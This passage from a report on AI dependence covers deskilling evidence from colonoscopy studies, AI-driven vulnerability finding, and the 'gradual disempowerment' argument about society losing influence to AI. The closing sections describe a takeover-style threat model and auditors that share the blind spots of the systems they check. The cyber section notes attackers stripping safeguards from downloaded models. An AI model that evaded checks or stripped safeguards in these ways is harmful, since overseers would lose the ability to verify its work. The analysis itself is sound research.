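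Huang and Vishnoi call the model "intentionally stylized" and do not fit it to real people. They report that two opposite outcomes also appear in variants with several skills, uneven AI performance, or learners who pick something up from the AI's work. In the last variant, skill no longer falls to zero in the low-skill outcome. If learners gain skill from studying the AI's output as strongly as they lose it through disuse, they keep half the AI's skill level.

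### Not learning, losing and not using

The model has one variable for skill, but "deskilling" can mean three things. A trainee who always has help may never learn the task. An experienced worker may lose the ability to do it. Or a worker may keep the ability but stop using it, as a driver with satellite navigation stops looking at road signs.

Failure to learn a skill, loss of a skill, and disuse need different tests. To find out whether trainees are failing to learn, researchers have to compare them with similar trainees who had no AI, because trainees who use AI may improve and still learn less than they would have without it. To detect loss, researchers have to check whether the same people do worse unaided than they used to. Disuse looks the same as loss at first, but people should recover quickly once they have a reason to pay attention, whereas someone who has lost a skill has to relearn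 it.

A related behaviour is overreliance, which *Measuring and Mitigating Overreliance to Build Human-Compatible AI* (Ibrahim, Collins and colleagues, 2025) defines as relying on AI more than its abilities justify, for instance by accepting a wrong answer. The paper treats overreliance as something a person does on a particular occasion, and distinguishes it from "overdependence", a settled pattern of letting AI replace one's own judgement. Either can occur without the other. For example, a programmer may accept one piece of insecure code when busy and still be fully able to write it correctly.

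Ibrahim and colleagues also distinguish narrow deskilling from broad deskilling. People who use calculators may get slower at mental arithmetic, but that is a small skill and calculators are highly reliable. Language models could weaken reasoning, writing and judgement together, and they aren't yet reliable across all of these. People also need these abilities to notice when the AI is wrong. The worry is reasonable, but most direct measurements are of a narrow skill.

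### Finding polyps in Poland

In a colonoscopy, a doctor examines the large bowel with a camera, looking for adenomas, growths that can turn into cancer. The adenoma detection rate is the share of examinations in which the doctor finds at least one. Doctors with higher rates prevent more cancers. Several companies sell AI systems that analyse the video and mark suspected growths on the screen. Zhou (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence in Colonoscopy*, cites a combined analysis of 44 randomised trials in which the detection rate was 44.7% with such systems and 36.7% without.

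The most widely discussed study of deskilling, *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues, 2025), looked at what happened when these systems were off. It used records from four Polish centres that introduced AI at the end of 2021. After that, the system switched on or off according to the date, so the same doctors worked with it on some days and without it on others. The study compared 795 examinations from the three months before the introduction with 648 that doctors did without AI in the three months after. It left out the first 100 examinations at each centre after the introduction, to give doctors time to get used to the system.

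The detection rate in colonoscopies done without AI fell from 28.4% to 22.4%. The 95% confidence interval for the drop runs from 1.6 to 10.5 percentage points, so its size is very uncertain. The drop remained after adjustment for patients' age and sex. The 19 doctors had each done more than 2,000 colonoscopies and had 28 years of experience on average, which rules out inexperience as an explanation.

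There are good reasons to hesitate before blaming the AI. Poland suspended its national screening programme on 1 January 2022, which freed the centres to take more patients from their waiting lists. They did 1,382 diagnostic examinations after the change, compared with 795 before. The extra patients may have differed in ways that the records don't capture. Zhou adds that the later patients examined without AI may not have been chosen at random. Withdrawal time, roughly how long a doctor spends inspecting the bowel while pulling the camera out, can also strongly affect detection, but the team had no data on it.

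Results from days when the AI was on make the decline harder to interpret. Detection on those days was 25.3%, higher than on days without it but lower than before the system arrived, although the second difference could be due to chance. In a randomised trial, the same device raised detection by about 20% in relative terms. The same increase would have taken the Polish doctors to about 34% from their old level, or to about 27% from the new level of 22.4%. The second figure is much closer to what happened, so something seems to have lowered detection whether or not the AI was on. That could happen if patients had fewer adenomas, or if doctors had become less attentive and the AI could not make up for everything they missed.

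Budzyń and colleagues draw a different conclusion from the same figures. Trials usually compare colonoscopies done with AI to those done without it. If exposure to AI makes doctors worse at working without it, trials in which the same doctors do both will overstate AI's benefit. Zhou thinks this is hard to establish without checking whether the doctors in each trial's comparison group had used AI.

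The differences between centres are another reason for caution. Rates fell by 12.1 and 8.4 points at the two centres with the highest initial rates, 39.7% and 29.4%, but by only about 4 points and 1 point at the other two. Budzyń and colleagues accept that regression to the mean may explain part of this. A centre that by chance has an unusually good three months will probably do less well in the next three, whether or not it introduces AI. The average number of advanced adenomas, the more dangerous kind, did not change.

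Venet Osmani of Queen Mary University of London, an outside expert quoted in Science Media Centre Spain's *The use of AI may lead to a loss of skills* (2025), also warned against concluding that AI alone was responsible. The study is still useful evidence because it used data from real patients, found a decline at all four centres, and tested doctors working without AI, which few studies of AI in medicine do.

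If exposure to AI did cause the decline, the doctors probably still had the ability but used it less, since three months is a short time to lose a skill built up over 28 years. Budzyń and colleagues suggest that people who expect help become less motivated and focused, and take less responsibility, when they decide without it. They cite an experiment in which doctors moved their eyes less during colonoscopy with AI, and another in which doctors reading mammograms detected less when they expected AI support.

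### No lasting loss in Norway

In a later trial, reported in *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists*, Pedersen, Mori and colleagues (2026) followed 13 Norwegian doctors through 5,013 colonoscopies between November 2021 and June 2025. Each doctor worked without AI, then with it, then without it again. Six were experienced, having done more than 1,000 colonoscopies, and seven had done between 100 and 1,000. The trial counted examinations in which the doctor found at least one polyp of 5 millimetres or more. This measure tracks the adenoma rate but isn't identical to it, so the Polish and Norwegian percentages below are not directly comparable.

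| Doctors | Before AI | With AI | Without AI, afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| Poland, experienced | 28.4% | 25.3% | 22.4% (AI still in use on other days) |
| Norway, experienced | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% (AI removed) |
| Norway, less experienced | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% (AI removed) |

The less experienced doctors found more polyps while they had AI. Afterwards, they did no worse than at the start, and their apparent remaining gain disappeared once the analysis accounted for differences between doctors. AI made no clear difference for the experienced group at any stage. Three of the six ended with a lower detection rate than they began with, and the other three with a higher one.

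This may not contradict the Polish result. For the experienced Norwegian doctors, the statistical uncertainty allows for anything from a fall to roughly 23% to a rise to roughly 31%, so a decline nearly as large as the Polish one is possible, though it is not the best estimate. Also, the Polish doctors' days without AI fell between days with it, while the Norwegians had stopped using it altogether. Pedersen and colleagues suggest that deskilling may fade once the AI is gone.

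That suggestion goes further than their data. The Norwegian trial did not test the doctors without AI during the period when they were using it, so it can't show whether they got worse and then recovered or never got worse. The experienced group gained nothing from the AI, and perhaps some of them ignored it. Pedersen and colleagues mention that doctors may have been reluctant to use a tool meant to improve them, and that some found its sound signal disturbing.

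The trial has other limits. Doctors judged polyp size by eye. Every doctor also went through the stages in the same order, so the less experienced ones had more months of practice by the end, which could have hidden a loss of skill. Three of them did 25 examinations or fewer in the last stage.

Pedersen and colleagues also describe a three-year study by Okumura and colleagues in which detection without AI held steady after AI was introduced, and doctors who were already good at finding adenomas improved faster. Pedersen and colleagues point out that over three years, doctors could have improved for other reasons. Still, the study is some evidence that doctors can become more skilled while using AI.

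*Augmentation or erosion?* (Sánchez, 2026), a review of AI and doctors' diagnostic performance, selected nine main studies. Only the Polish one measured skill after exposure to AI. Sánchez treats its result as a signal worth investigating and concludes that existing research doesn't establish how large or lasting any harm is. The Norwegian trial supports that caution. Together, the colonoscopy studies suggest that a modest decline in skill is plausible during periods of AI use, and they give no sign of permanent damage.

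### When experts say they are losing their touch

Cancer specialists in one North American hospital system used an AI system that drafts radiation treatment plans. *From Future of Work to Future of Workers* (Ehsan, McNutt and colleagues, 2026) covers its first 12 months of routine use at five sites. Planning became 15% faster, and staff reported more confidence. A few months in, some began to worry, and one said, "My intuition is rusting." Another admitted accepting suggestions without any idea why the AI had made them.

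Ehsan and colleagues studied 42 people (15 radiation oncologists, along with physicists, treatment planners and administrators) through 24 interviews, 5 workshops and 52 sessions in which participants thought aloud as they worked. They conclude that the clinicians' manual skills declined, and they call the early stage of this decline "asymptomatic" because the hospital's usual performance measures did not reveal it.

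Self-reports like these can reveal problems that nobody thought to measure, but they are weaker evidence of how much skill anyone lost. Many participants had feared from the start that AI would sideline or replace them, and people with that fear may notice every lapse in their skills. But people can also lose skill without noticing, so self-reports could understate the loss. Testing participants' planning without AI at the beginning and end of the year would have helped to settle this.

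During the year, staff asked for help in judging when to rely on the system, and the researchers added a feature that showed what colleagues had done with earlier plans, when and why. Ehsan and colleagues report that the feature helped clinicians resist overreliance and stay critically engaged. The result is encouraging, but the evidence for it has the same limits as the evidence for the decline.

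### Learners, and people who follow bad advice

The doctors in Poland and the specialists in North America already had their skills, but learners who rely on AI may never acquire them. Huang and Vishnoi cite experiments on writing, programming and mathematics in which AI raised immediate performance but people later remembered less, were less able to apply what they had learned to new problems, or did worse on a test without help. One is a high-school mathematics experiment by Hamsa Bastani and colleagues (2025), who warn in their paper's title that generative AI "without guardrails can harm learning".

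When test scores fall after such an experiment, it is more often because students practised less and learned less than the comparison group than because they lost a skill they already had. This is still harmful, and it may be harder to repair than an expert's lapse, because the expert can go back to an old habit that the student never formed.

Other results are easy to overinterpret. Zhou cites an experiment in which people who wrote essays with ChatGPT showed lower brain activity than people who wrote without AI. They may have learned less, but brain activity measures effort during the task, not ability afterwards. People who use a calculator for long division would presumably also show less activity.

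Sánchez's review covers experiments on overreliance in doctors. When an AI gave wrong suggestions or missed a cancer, doctors read the images much less accurately. Wrong advice also misled doctors trained in AI literacy, so teaching people how AI works does not seem to be enough to prevent overreliance. These experiments don't measure deskilling, since a doctor who follows bad advice from an AI may still diagnose well without it. But overreliance could contribute to deskilling, because someone who accepts advice without checking it gets no practice in checking.

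People also rely on AI too little. In a randomised trial in Sánchez's review, doctors with access to OpenAI's GPT-4 scored 76% on diagnostic reasoning, and doctors without it scored 74%. The model alone scored 92%. A learner in Huang and Vishnoi's equations would delegate more in response to such a gap. The doctors had little chance to discover it, and some may have trusted themselves more than the machine. Relying too little on the model lowered their accuracy in the trial, but in ordinary work it might help preserve their skills.

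Ibrahim and colleagues also used three language models to sort 1,339 entries in the AI Incident Database, a public collection of AI failures. They found that cases of overreliance increased between 2015 and 2025. But AI incidents of every kind also increased, and overreliance made up a fairly steady share of them, so the figures don't show that individual users have become more careless.

### Designs that might protect skill

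The model suggests ways to protect skill. Suppose the AI's skill is 0.7, so that the lighter user's skill falls toward zero. If that learner counted an extra loss of 0.16 for each delegated task, to reflect the missed practice, they would act as if the AI's skill were 0.5 and end up highly skilled. A teacher could get the same result with penalties. In Huang and Vishnoi's version, the teacher gives a harsher mark to work identified as AI-made, and detecting about three-quarters of it would be enough in this example. Real detection may be less dependable. Such a rule also makes sense only where the purpose of the task is to learn, so a hospital would have no reason to penalize a correct diagnosis made by AI.

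A third measure is to make people quicker to reduce their use of AI when it does worse than they do. This helps only learners who sometimes outperform the AI, so it becomes less useful as the AI improves.

Researchers have tested few of these ideas on people. Budzyń and colleagues propose trying AI that explains its outputs, and "cognitive forcing", which makes people commit to their own judgement before they see the AI's output. The feature that Ehsan and colleagues added is one of the few designs with any field evidence. Regular practice without AI is the most obvious remedy, but the trials above don't test it directly. The Polish doctors worked without AI on about 47% of examinations after it was introduced and may have got worse anyway, so unaided work may not be enough if people do it with less care.

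Advice about who should use AI also conflicts. Pedersen and colleagues recommend giving it first to trainees and early-career doctors, because those were the groups that found more polyps with it. In Huang and Vishnoi's model, beginners are the most likely to become permanently reliant on it. The Norwegian results favour the first view, but even the least experienced doctors in that trial had done 100 colonoscopies before it began. A hospital could reasonably act on both by having trainees reach a basic standard unaided before they get the AI.

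### Which parts of the model have been tested?

Strong evidence shows that AI improves immediate performance on some tasks, though the experienced Norwegian doctors did not benefit. Evidence on whether delegating work to AI weakens unaided skill is mixed.

This research has barely tested the second equation, in which people delegate more when AI does better than they do. Whether the AI was on depended on the date in Poland and on the trial's design in Norway. The doctors could pay more or less attention to the system, but they couldn't choose how many examinations to do with it. These trials therefore resemble the version of the model with fixed delegation, which has only one long-run outcome, so they can't show whether people who start with slightly different habits drift apart.

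Colonoscopy also fits the first equation poorly. In the model, either the person or the AI does each task. A doctor using a detection system still guides the camera, looks at the bowel and removes the polyps, and so gets some practice. Skills may be lost faster in jobs where the AI does the whole task, but no trial here covers such a job.

Nobody has observed the two long-run outcomes or the boundary between them. Huang and Vishnoi describe a study that could look for them by recording which tasks people hand over, giving them occasional tasks to do alone, and measuring the AI's performance on the same kind of work. From these records, a researcher could estimate each person's skill and reliance, work out where the boundary should be, and check whether people on opposite sides of it diverge. The study would be hard to run because people would need to be free to choose which tasks to hand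 over, and it would have to last long enough for their habits to settle. It would also have to account for AI systems improving in the meantime.

The model predicts a surprisingly quick recovery once delegation stops. If the heavier user permanently loses the AI at time 20, with a skill of 0.04, only the practice term remains in the first equation, and skill returns to 0.4 after about 3.5 time units, much less time than the decline took. In the model, then, people remain unskilled because they keep delegating, and they can relearn whenever they stop. But the model assumes that they get feedback on every attempt and can do the work badly for a while without serious consequences. That is true of a trainee in a classroom, but not of an accounts office that loses its AI system in the week when wages are due, and the colleagues who could have taught the others may have left.

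The evidence on recovery is even weaker. To observe recovery, researchers would have to test the same people without AI before they start using it, while they are using it for other work, and some time after they give it up. The Polish study included the first two tests, and the Norwegian trial included the first and third.

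## Does using AI to defend against AI deepen dependence?

Defensive AI, which protects against harms that other AI systems cause or enable, is the closest counterpart of the seawall. Both work against a growing hazard, but the people they protect may end up with few options except more of the same protection. For example, a security team that has lost skills by relying on AI has no time to relearn them if the system fails during an attack.

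Most of the evidence comes from computer security. A flaw is a mistake in a program that an attacker could use. Security researchers call this a vulnerability, a word that has a broader meaning in climate policy. An exploit is code that takes advantage of a flaw, and a patch is a change to the program that removes the flaw.

### The case for defensive AI

The main argument for using AI in defense is speed. Tyler Nighswander, a researcher at the security company Theori, told Cybersecurity Dive that AI can now do in hours a software assessment that used to take several people six months. Attackers can work just as fast with AI, so a company that relies on people alone to find its flaws may learn about them too late. In *Expanding Project Glasswing* (June 2026), Anthropic said it expected many rivals to match its Claude Mythos Preview model within 6 to 12 months, and warned that they could release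 such models without safeguards against misuse.

Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of the Ethereum blockchain, made a more general argument in a 2023 essay that Bernardi and colleagues cite. Some technologies make attack easier and others make protection easier, and he thinks people live more freely where protection is easier. He therefore wants society to deliberately speed up protective technologies, and he wants them decentralised so that nobody gains power over the people they protect. A strong model that one company provides to approved customers speeds up protection but isn't decentralised.

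Bernardi and colleagues point out that widely available AI systems may lag behind the best ones, so defenders who get the best systems first could fix flaws before criminals have a model able to find them. Those flaws would stay fixed even after criminals got better models. The plan works only if developers write the patches, and users install them, before that happens.

### The AI Cyber Challenge

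DARPA, the research agency of the US Defense Department, tested whether AI could find and fix flaws without human help. For the final of its AI Cyber Challenge in August 2025, the organisers planted 63 flaws in real software, and seven teams' systems searched 54 million lines of code. DARPA's *AI Cyber Challenge marks pivotal inflection point for cyber defense* (2025) reports that the systems found 54 of the flaws (86%) and patched 43 (68%). In the semifinal a year earlier, the figures were 37% and 25%. The teams submitted patches in 45 minutes on average, for about $152 per task.

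The systems also found 18 flaws that nobody had planted. According to CyberScoop, they patched 11 of the 12 in Java programs and none of the six in C programs. This matters because much of the software in operating systems and industrial equipment is written in C.

After the final, DARPA paid the teams to work on software in everyday use. By March 2026 the teams had found 83 flaws in more than 30 projects, including Android and Linux, according to Cybersecurity Dive. They first had to adapt their systems, partly because the contest's planted flaws differed from real ones and partly because a program had scored the contest, so the systems hadn't needed to write reports that people could read.

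### Strong models for defenders in 2026

In April 2026 Anthropic launched Project Glasswing, which gave about 50 organisations, including Apple, Microsoft and the Linux Foundation, access to Mythos Preview while withholding it from the public. In June it added about 150 organisations in more than 15 countries, some of them in power, water and health care. The Hacker News' *Anthropic Expands Claude Access for Vetted Cyber Teams* (2026) reports Anthropic's claim, based on a survey of some of the partners, that the programme uncovered at least 129,000 verified flaws between April and July.

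OpenAI runs a similar programme called Daybreak. In November 2026 it released GPT-6 Cyber, a model trained to find and exploit software flaws, to selected Daybreak customers. OpenAI's researchers had used the model to find 81 previously unknown high-severity flaws in the Firefox browser (Help Net Security, *OpenAI’s GPT-6 Cyber found 81 Firefox flaws earlier AI testing missed*, 2026) and to develop exploits for 948 flaws in the Linux kernel. According to IBTimes Australia's *OpenAI Releases GPT-6 Cyber to Vetted Security Teams*, OpenAI is backing a $1 billion programme to subsidise access for government agencies and essential services, and outsiders have verified little of what the company claims for the model.

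Software flaws have been fixed much more slowly than they have been found. Anthropic (2026) publishes a dashboard of the flaws it has reported to open-source projects, whose code anyone can use and volunteers often maintain. Coopersmith (2026), in *Anthropic's coordinated vulnerability disclosure dashboard*, recorded the dashboard's figures for May, which can be compared with November's.

| | 22 May 2026 | 2 November 2026 |
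|---|---|---|
| Flaws reported | 1,596 | 5,087 |
| Projects affected | 281 | 680 |
| Flaws patched | 97 | 629 |
| Flaws reported with no known patch | 1,499 | 4,458 |

Maintainers patched about 100 flaws a month over this period. At that rate they would need almost four years to clear the backlog, even if Anthropic reported no more flaws. In June, Anthropic estimated that defenders had at most a year before similar models spread.

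The backlog probably overstates the danger, since some reports are wrong or trivial. The security company VulnCheck notes in *After 7-months, Glasswing Overwelms Maintainers with Underwhelming Findings* (2026) that the maintainers of curl, a tool for transferring data, rejected 19 of 34 published reports. It also found that attackers had exploited only 2 of the 442 catalogued flaws it could attribute to Anthropic. The patches may have arrived in time, or few of the flaws may have been useful to attackers.

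Companies that fix their own code patch flaws faster than volunteers do. In the three weeks after Anthropic released a scanning product called Claude Security, customers used it to patch over 2,100 flaws, according to Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026). Some volunteers have asked Anthropic to slow down its reports of flaws.

### Protection that lasts and protection that must keep running

A software patch remains useful after its developers lose access to the AI that found the flaw. So does a formally verified program, meaning one mathematically proven to meet its specification. But an AI system that continuously monitors a network for intruders protects the network only while it runs, and only if its owners can trust its reports.

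The library wolfSSL, which billions of devices use to secure their connections, is a case of lasting protection. Mythos Preview found a flaw that would have let an attacker forge certificates, the digital documents that prove a website's identity, and so run a fake bank site that looked genuine. The maintainers patched it. Of the four mechanisms behind the damage from seawalls and air conditioning, only one clearly applies:

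- Exposure hardly changes, because few people will hear of the repair, let alone put more of their business online because of it.
- The patch feeds back to the hazard for a while. Attackers can study it to learn where the flaw was, which puts devices whose owners haven't installed it in more danger.
- Developers might take less care if they expect an AI scan to catch their mistakes. That is a risk of routine scanning, and one repair adds little to it.
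- There is no lock-in. If Anthropic withdrew its model tomorrow, the repaired certificate check would go on working.

In a contrasting case, Mythos Preview helped a bank in Project Glasswing detect and stop a fraudulent $1.5 million transfer after a criminal took over a customer's email account and made fake phone calls. Suppose the bank now has an AI system check every large transfer. What follows is a hypothesis about how this could go wrong, since nobody has published a study of such a bank over several years.

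Suppose a bank uses AI to screen transfer requests for fraud. Fraud losses fall, so the bank raises its limit on same-day transfers, and more money is exposed whenever the system fails. Criminals learn which requests get through and use their own AI to imitate them, or they move on to banks without such a system, which Juhola and colleagues would call shifting vulnerability. Staff have less reason to phone customers about odd requests. After a few years the fraud team is small, there are too many transfers for people to check, and the bank can't switch the system off without stopping payments.

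All four mechanisms could operate at this bank, but it could limit them. It could keep a rule that any transfer above a certain size needs a call to a number already on file. The rule takes time and annoys customers, but it works when the AI system is down. Keeping the old transfer limit would hold exposure steady.

Lasting protection can still require continuing effort. Mozilla fixed 271 flaws in Firefox 150 while testing Mythos Preview, more than ten times as many as it had found in Firefox 148 with an earlier Anthropic model. Months later, OpenAI's researchers found another 81. Each patch is permanent, but every stronger model gives attackers a reason to search again, so defenders have to search again too, like a town that keeps raising its levee.

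HotHardware's *Anthropic Project Glasswing Targets Safer AI Agents Before They Go Rogue* reports Mozilla's hope that AI will eventually end the era of zero-days, flaws that attackers find before the developers do. That would require programmers to fix flaws faster than they add new ones. If they do, each new model should find fewer serious flaws in code that earlier models have already searched. The Firefox figures don't show whether this is happening, because Anthropic doesn't sort the 271 flaws by severity.

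Rebuilding software so that whole classes of flaw cannot occur would leave fewer flaws to find. About two-thirds of the catalogue entries on Anthropic's dashboard are memory errors, in which a program reads or writes outside the memory it should be using. Languages such as Rust prevent most of these errors by design, and Anthropic suggests using its models to rewrite old programs in them. TNW (2026) reports that Anthropic has also put $35 million of credits into a fund for open-source security, which will support designs that prevent whole classes of attack. Rewriting wolfSSL in such a language would not have prevented its flaw, which was in how the program checked certificates.

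Subsidies given as credits pay for the use of one supplier's models. A water company that spends its credits on repairing its software keeps the benefit when they run out, but one that spends them on monitoring must then pay full price or go without monitoring.

### Who checks the AI's work?

Bernardi and colleagues worry that institutions will need AI auditors once people can no longer check what AI systems produce. A small version of this problem already exists in software security. By November 2026, Anthropic's models had flagged 37,966 possible flaws, and outside security firms had reviewed 6,376 of them. Anthropic calls human review the rate-limiting step. It has sent 3,225 findings to maintainers without an independent check, sometimes at their request, and VulnCheck complains that Anthropic's newer scanning service leaves validation to maintainers.

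An obvious way to clear such a queue is to have another AI system review it. For now, a person has to approve any fix from Claude Security before a company deploys it, SecurityWeek reports. That rule is worth keeping because AI-written patches can introduce new risks, according to findings by the security companies 1Password and Veracode cited in The Hacker News. But it offers little protection if the approver has hundreds of patches to read in a morning.

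How much people have to trust the AI depends on what it produces. If it reports a flaw, it can supply an exploit that an engineer can run on a test machine to confirm the flaw. If it supplies a proof that a program is correct, a small, simple program can check the proof, although people still have to decide whether the specification describes what they want. But monitoring mostly produces reports that nothing is wrong, and a report that nobody entered the network last night is hard to verify without searching the network again.

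An AI auditor helps less if it shares the weaknesses of the system it checks. Suppose an AI system writes 10,000 patches, and 100 of them have serious mistakes. An auditor that misses 5% of the bad patches lets 5 through. An auditor built on the same model as the system may miss the kinds of mistakes the system makes. If it misses half of the bad patches, it lets 50 through, but its reports look just as reassuring.

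People can tell these auditors apart without reading every patch. If engineers examine 500 approved patches at random, they have about a 92% chance of finding at least one bad patch when the auditor let 50 through, and about a 22% chance when it let through only 5. This works only if the engineers can recognise a bad patch unaided, a skill that heavy use of AI may weaken. An institution that stops employing such engineers can still buy a second auditor, but it has no independent way to judge either one.

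### What refusing would cost

None of this makes going without defensive AI safer. A hospital that refuses AI scanning keeps all the flaws in its software, and attackers can use AI to search for them whether or not the hospital does. Leaving a known type of flaw in place to avoid dependence is hard to defend by the test of "relative to alternatives", because finding and fixing it creates little dependence.

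Many organisations are refusing to use AI for defence or are adopting it slowly. Nighswander said that Theori had signed agreements with fewer than five operators of critical infrastructure to search for flaws. Some organisations don't understand how the tools would work in their systems, some can't get permission, and some believe their human teams are sufficient, much as people who live behind an old levee trust it to protect them.

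Suppliers' restrictions can also leave defenders exposed. The Vanguard USA's *OpenAI opens GPT-6 Cyber to Daybreak Red customers* reports security researchers' complaint that limits on OpenAI's defensive tier put them at a disadvantage against attackers, who can download other models and remove the safeguards. But when a supplier loosens its limits for approved customers, protection depends on how well it vets them and how well they guard their accounts. When Anthropic tested Claude Opus 5.5 on 50 cyber tasks, its safeguards blocked 46 for customers with the basic level of defensive access. They blocked none for approved teams that test systems by attacking them, and the model completed 34, as many as with no safeguards.

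The argument for adoption is weaker for continuous monitoring, because organisations have other options. Anthropic itself recommends secure default settings, thorough logs and multi-factor authentication, which requires proof of identity beyond a password. Bernardi and colleagues add spare capacity, such as backup power for hospitals. A small clinic with all of these could reasonably decide against an AI monitor, but a large bank facing thousands of automated attack attempts a day probably could not. The bank would instead need to decide which checks to keep alongside the monitor.

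Repairs made to open-source code with AI can benefit even organisations that refuse AI, whereas monitoring protects only those that have it. Makers of industrial equipment often build on open-source code, so the repairs can reach customers who never dealt with an AI company.

### When many defenders share a few suppliers

In August 2026 OpenAI opened Daybreak to Accenture, IBM, CrowdStrike, Cisco, Sophos and Cloudflare, which will use OpenAI's models to protect their own customers (Engadget, *OpenAI gives Daybreak partners access to a more powerful cybersecurity model*). Cisco and CrowdStrike are also in Anthropic's programme (Help Net Security, *Anthropic*, 2026). A school that buys security from one of these firms may depend on an AI company without knowing it. The DARPA tools are open source and cheaper to run, but all seven teams in the final received model credits from Anthropic, Google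 and OpenAI.

This is evidence of concentration, but there is no public record of an AI supplier's failure disabling many defenders at once. The clearest precedent comes from ordinary software: in July 2024, CrowdStrike sent out a faulty update to its security product that crashed about 8.5 million Windows computers, by Microsoft's estimate. Airlines cancelled flights and hospitals postponed treatment. The product needed frequent updates and deep access to each machine to do its job, and an AI monitor would need both too. A supplier could also withdraw its model, by choice or on a government's order.

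Using two suppliers is safer than using one only if either can do the whole job. Suppose each is unavailable 1% of the time, independently of the other. A security firm that can switch between them loses its service 0.01% of the time. A firm that uses one to screen email and the other to watch the network is missing part of its protection about 2% of the time, about twice as often as if it relied on a single supplier for both.

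Even without an outage, sharing a supplier can also leave the same flaws in everyone's software. If every maintainer scans with the same model, the flaws it misses remain, and a different model may find them all. Earlier models had missed the 81 Firefox flaws that GPT-6 Cyber found, but GPT-6 Cyber was also newer and stronger than those models. To measure how much protection a second supplier adds, researchers could run two equally strong models from different companies over the same code and count the flaws that only one of them finds.

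## Could delegation across society end in human disempowerment?

In *Gradual Disempowerment*, Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025) describe a loss of human influence in which everything keeps running, unlike the failure of an AI supplier, which customers notice and want fixed. They argue that economies, governments and cultures treat people tolerably well largely because they need people, and that this need will shrink as AI takes over more of the work. This could happen without any AI system rebelling or anyone planning it. The argument draws on history and economics, not experiments. Kulveit and colleagues also published it at the International Conference on Machine Learning as a position paper, a format for defending a view.

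### Six premises

Kulveit and colleagues use "alignment" to mean how far a system satisfies what people want, and they apply the word to economies and states as well as to AI. Their argument has six steps:

1. Economies, states and cultures broadly give people what they want, but nothing guarantees this.
2. People keep these systems aligned partly by deliberate acts, such as voting, striking and choosing what to buy. They also have influence without trying, because the systems can't run without human work and thought.
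3. If the systems come to need people less, both kinds of influence weaken.
4. Some incentives already reward outcomes that are bad for people, and AI may follow those incentives more effectively than people do.
5. The systems affect one another, so a loss of influence in one can lead to losses in the others.
6. If all of them drift away from human interests together, people end up unable to command resources or influence outcomes, and perhaps unable to support themselves.

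The first five premises are empirical. The sixth combines a forecast with a value judgement, since somebody has to decide which forms of influence matter and whose interests count, as *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* points out. The argument depends most on the third premise. That premise assumes that AI will be able to replace people in nearly every role, which it can't yet do, and that institutions neglect people they no longer need.

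People are both the main producers and the main customers in the economy. Pay for work has made up about 60% of US economic output for over a century, and consumer spending makes up about 70%. Earlier machines took over narrow tasks and left people to do more complex ones, but AI could eventually do the complex ones too. Kulveit and colleagues sketch a simplified model in which wages rise as automation spreads and then collapse before automation is complete, so if the model is right, rising wages are not evidence that people are safe.

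The best evidence for the third premise comes from rentier states, which live on income such as oil revenue. They need their citizens' taxes less and tend to be less responsive to their citizens. The comparison may understate the risk from AI, because even an oil state needs human police and soldiers, who may refuse an order or join an uprising, and a state with automated security forces might not need them. It may also overstate the risk, because institutions that already work may survive a change in where the money comes from. Norway was a democracy before it found oil and has remained one.

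The cultural part of the argument is the hardest to test. Until now, beliefs and customs have needed people to carry them, so an ideology that destroyed its followers tended to disappear with them. AI systems could keep spreading such an ideology whether or not anyone survived. Kulveit and colleagues also describe a milder outcome. They compare it with the position of many Indigenous peoples in North America, whose art and traditions reach more people through modern tools but who have little influence in the states around them.

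### The pressure to delegate

Suppose a freight broker takes in $100 for every $96 it spends. Its rivals start letting AI agree prices without human approval, which cuts their costs by $3, and they lower their prices by the same amount. The broker matches their prices but still pays people to approve each deal, so it now takes in $97 and spends $96. Its profit has fallen from $4 to $1, and another round of cuts would put it out of business.

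Kulveit and colleagues expect this kind of pressure throughout the economy. They add that a firm can copy an AI system for the price of the computing, while training a person takes years. Employers also pay taxes and follow labour laws for their staff, but few equivalent rules apply to AI. People who expect a machine to take over an occupation have less reason to train for it, which makes the machine more necessary. Governments face similar pressure from military and economic rivals, and some rulers may prefer AI officials because they don't take bribes or object to orders on grounds of conscience.

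The strength of this pressure is an empirical question. The broker that kept its human approvals wins if AI makes pricing mistakes that cost more than $3, or if customers will pay extra to deal with a person.

For the broker, adopting AI is a sensible adjustment to what its rivals have done. But many such adjustments can together leave a society less able to change course, which resembles maladaptation in climate policy. This comparison is an inference, because Kulveit and colleagues use the word "maladaptive" only for harmful cultural practices.

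### A tax agency over several rounds

A hypothetical national tax agency has 1,000 inspectors, each of whom can settle 100 disputed returns a year. The figures are invented, but each step in the example is based on a pressure that Kulveit and colleagues describe.

Companies begin using AI to find tax deductions, and the number of disputed returns triples. The tax agency brings in an AI system to settle the simple cases, inspectors handle the rest, and the arrangement works well.

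In the second round, companies learn which claims the system accepts and use AI to write more of them. The agency lets the system settle all but the largest disputes. Because the agency is keeping up with the claims, the finance ministry stops replacing inspectors who retire.

By the third round, parliament has passed more complicated tax rules because the AI system can easily apply any rule. Most taxpayers now need AI to file a return. The remaining inspectors review summaries that another AI system prepares, and few of them have worked through a large case alone.

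| Round | Disputed returns a year | Inspectors needed without AI | Inspectors employed | Share they could settle without AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before AI | 100,000 | 1,000 | 1,000 | 100% |
| First | 300,000 | 3,000 | 1,000 | 33% |
| Second | 600,000 | 6,000 | 600 | 10% |
| Third | 1,000,000 | 10,000 | 200 | 2% |

The last column is generous, because it assumes that the inspectors have kept their skills.

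In a fourth round, employers replace so many workers that income tax on wages shrinks, and most tax revenue comes from a few companies that own AI systems. The government uses this revenue to support people who have lost their jobs. Kulveit and colleagues discuss this remedy and call the result a shifted burden. The payments protect households against the loss of wages, but they also make households depend on the state as the state comes to depend less on them. In Juhola and colleagues' terms, that looks like rebounding vulnerability.

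The agency made a defensible choice in every round. It could not stop companies from using AI, and if it had not adopted AI itself, unsettled returns would have kept piling up. Simplifying the tax rules in the first round would have been better, because it would have left less to dispute, but only parliament could do that. Judging a choice "relative to alternatives" therefore requires specifying whose alternatives are meant. Adopting AI was sound given the agency's options, but it may have been maladaptive given the country's.

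Delegation across many institutions also makes it harder for any one of them to recover. If only the tax agency had automated, it could borrow investigators from the customs service or hire accountants from banks, but if those institutions have gone through the same rounds of automation, there is hardly anyone to borrow or hire.

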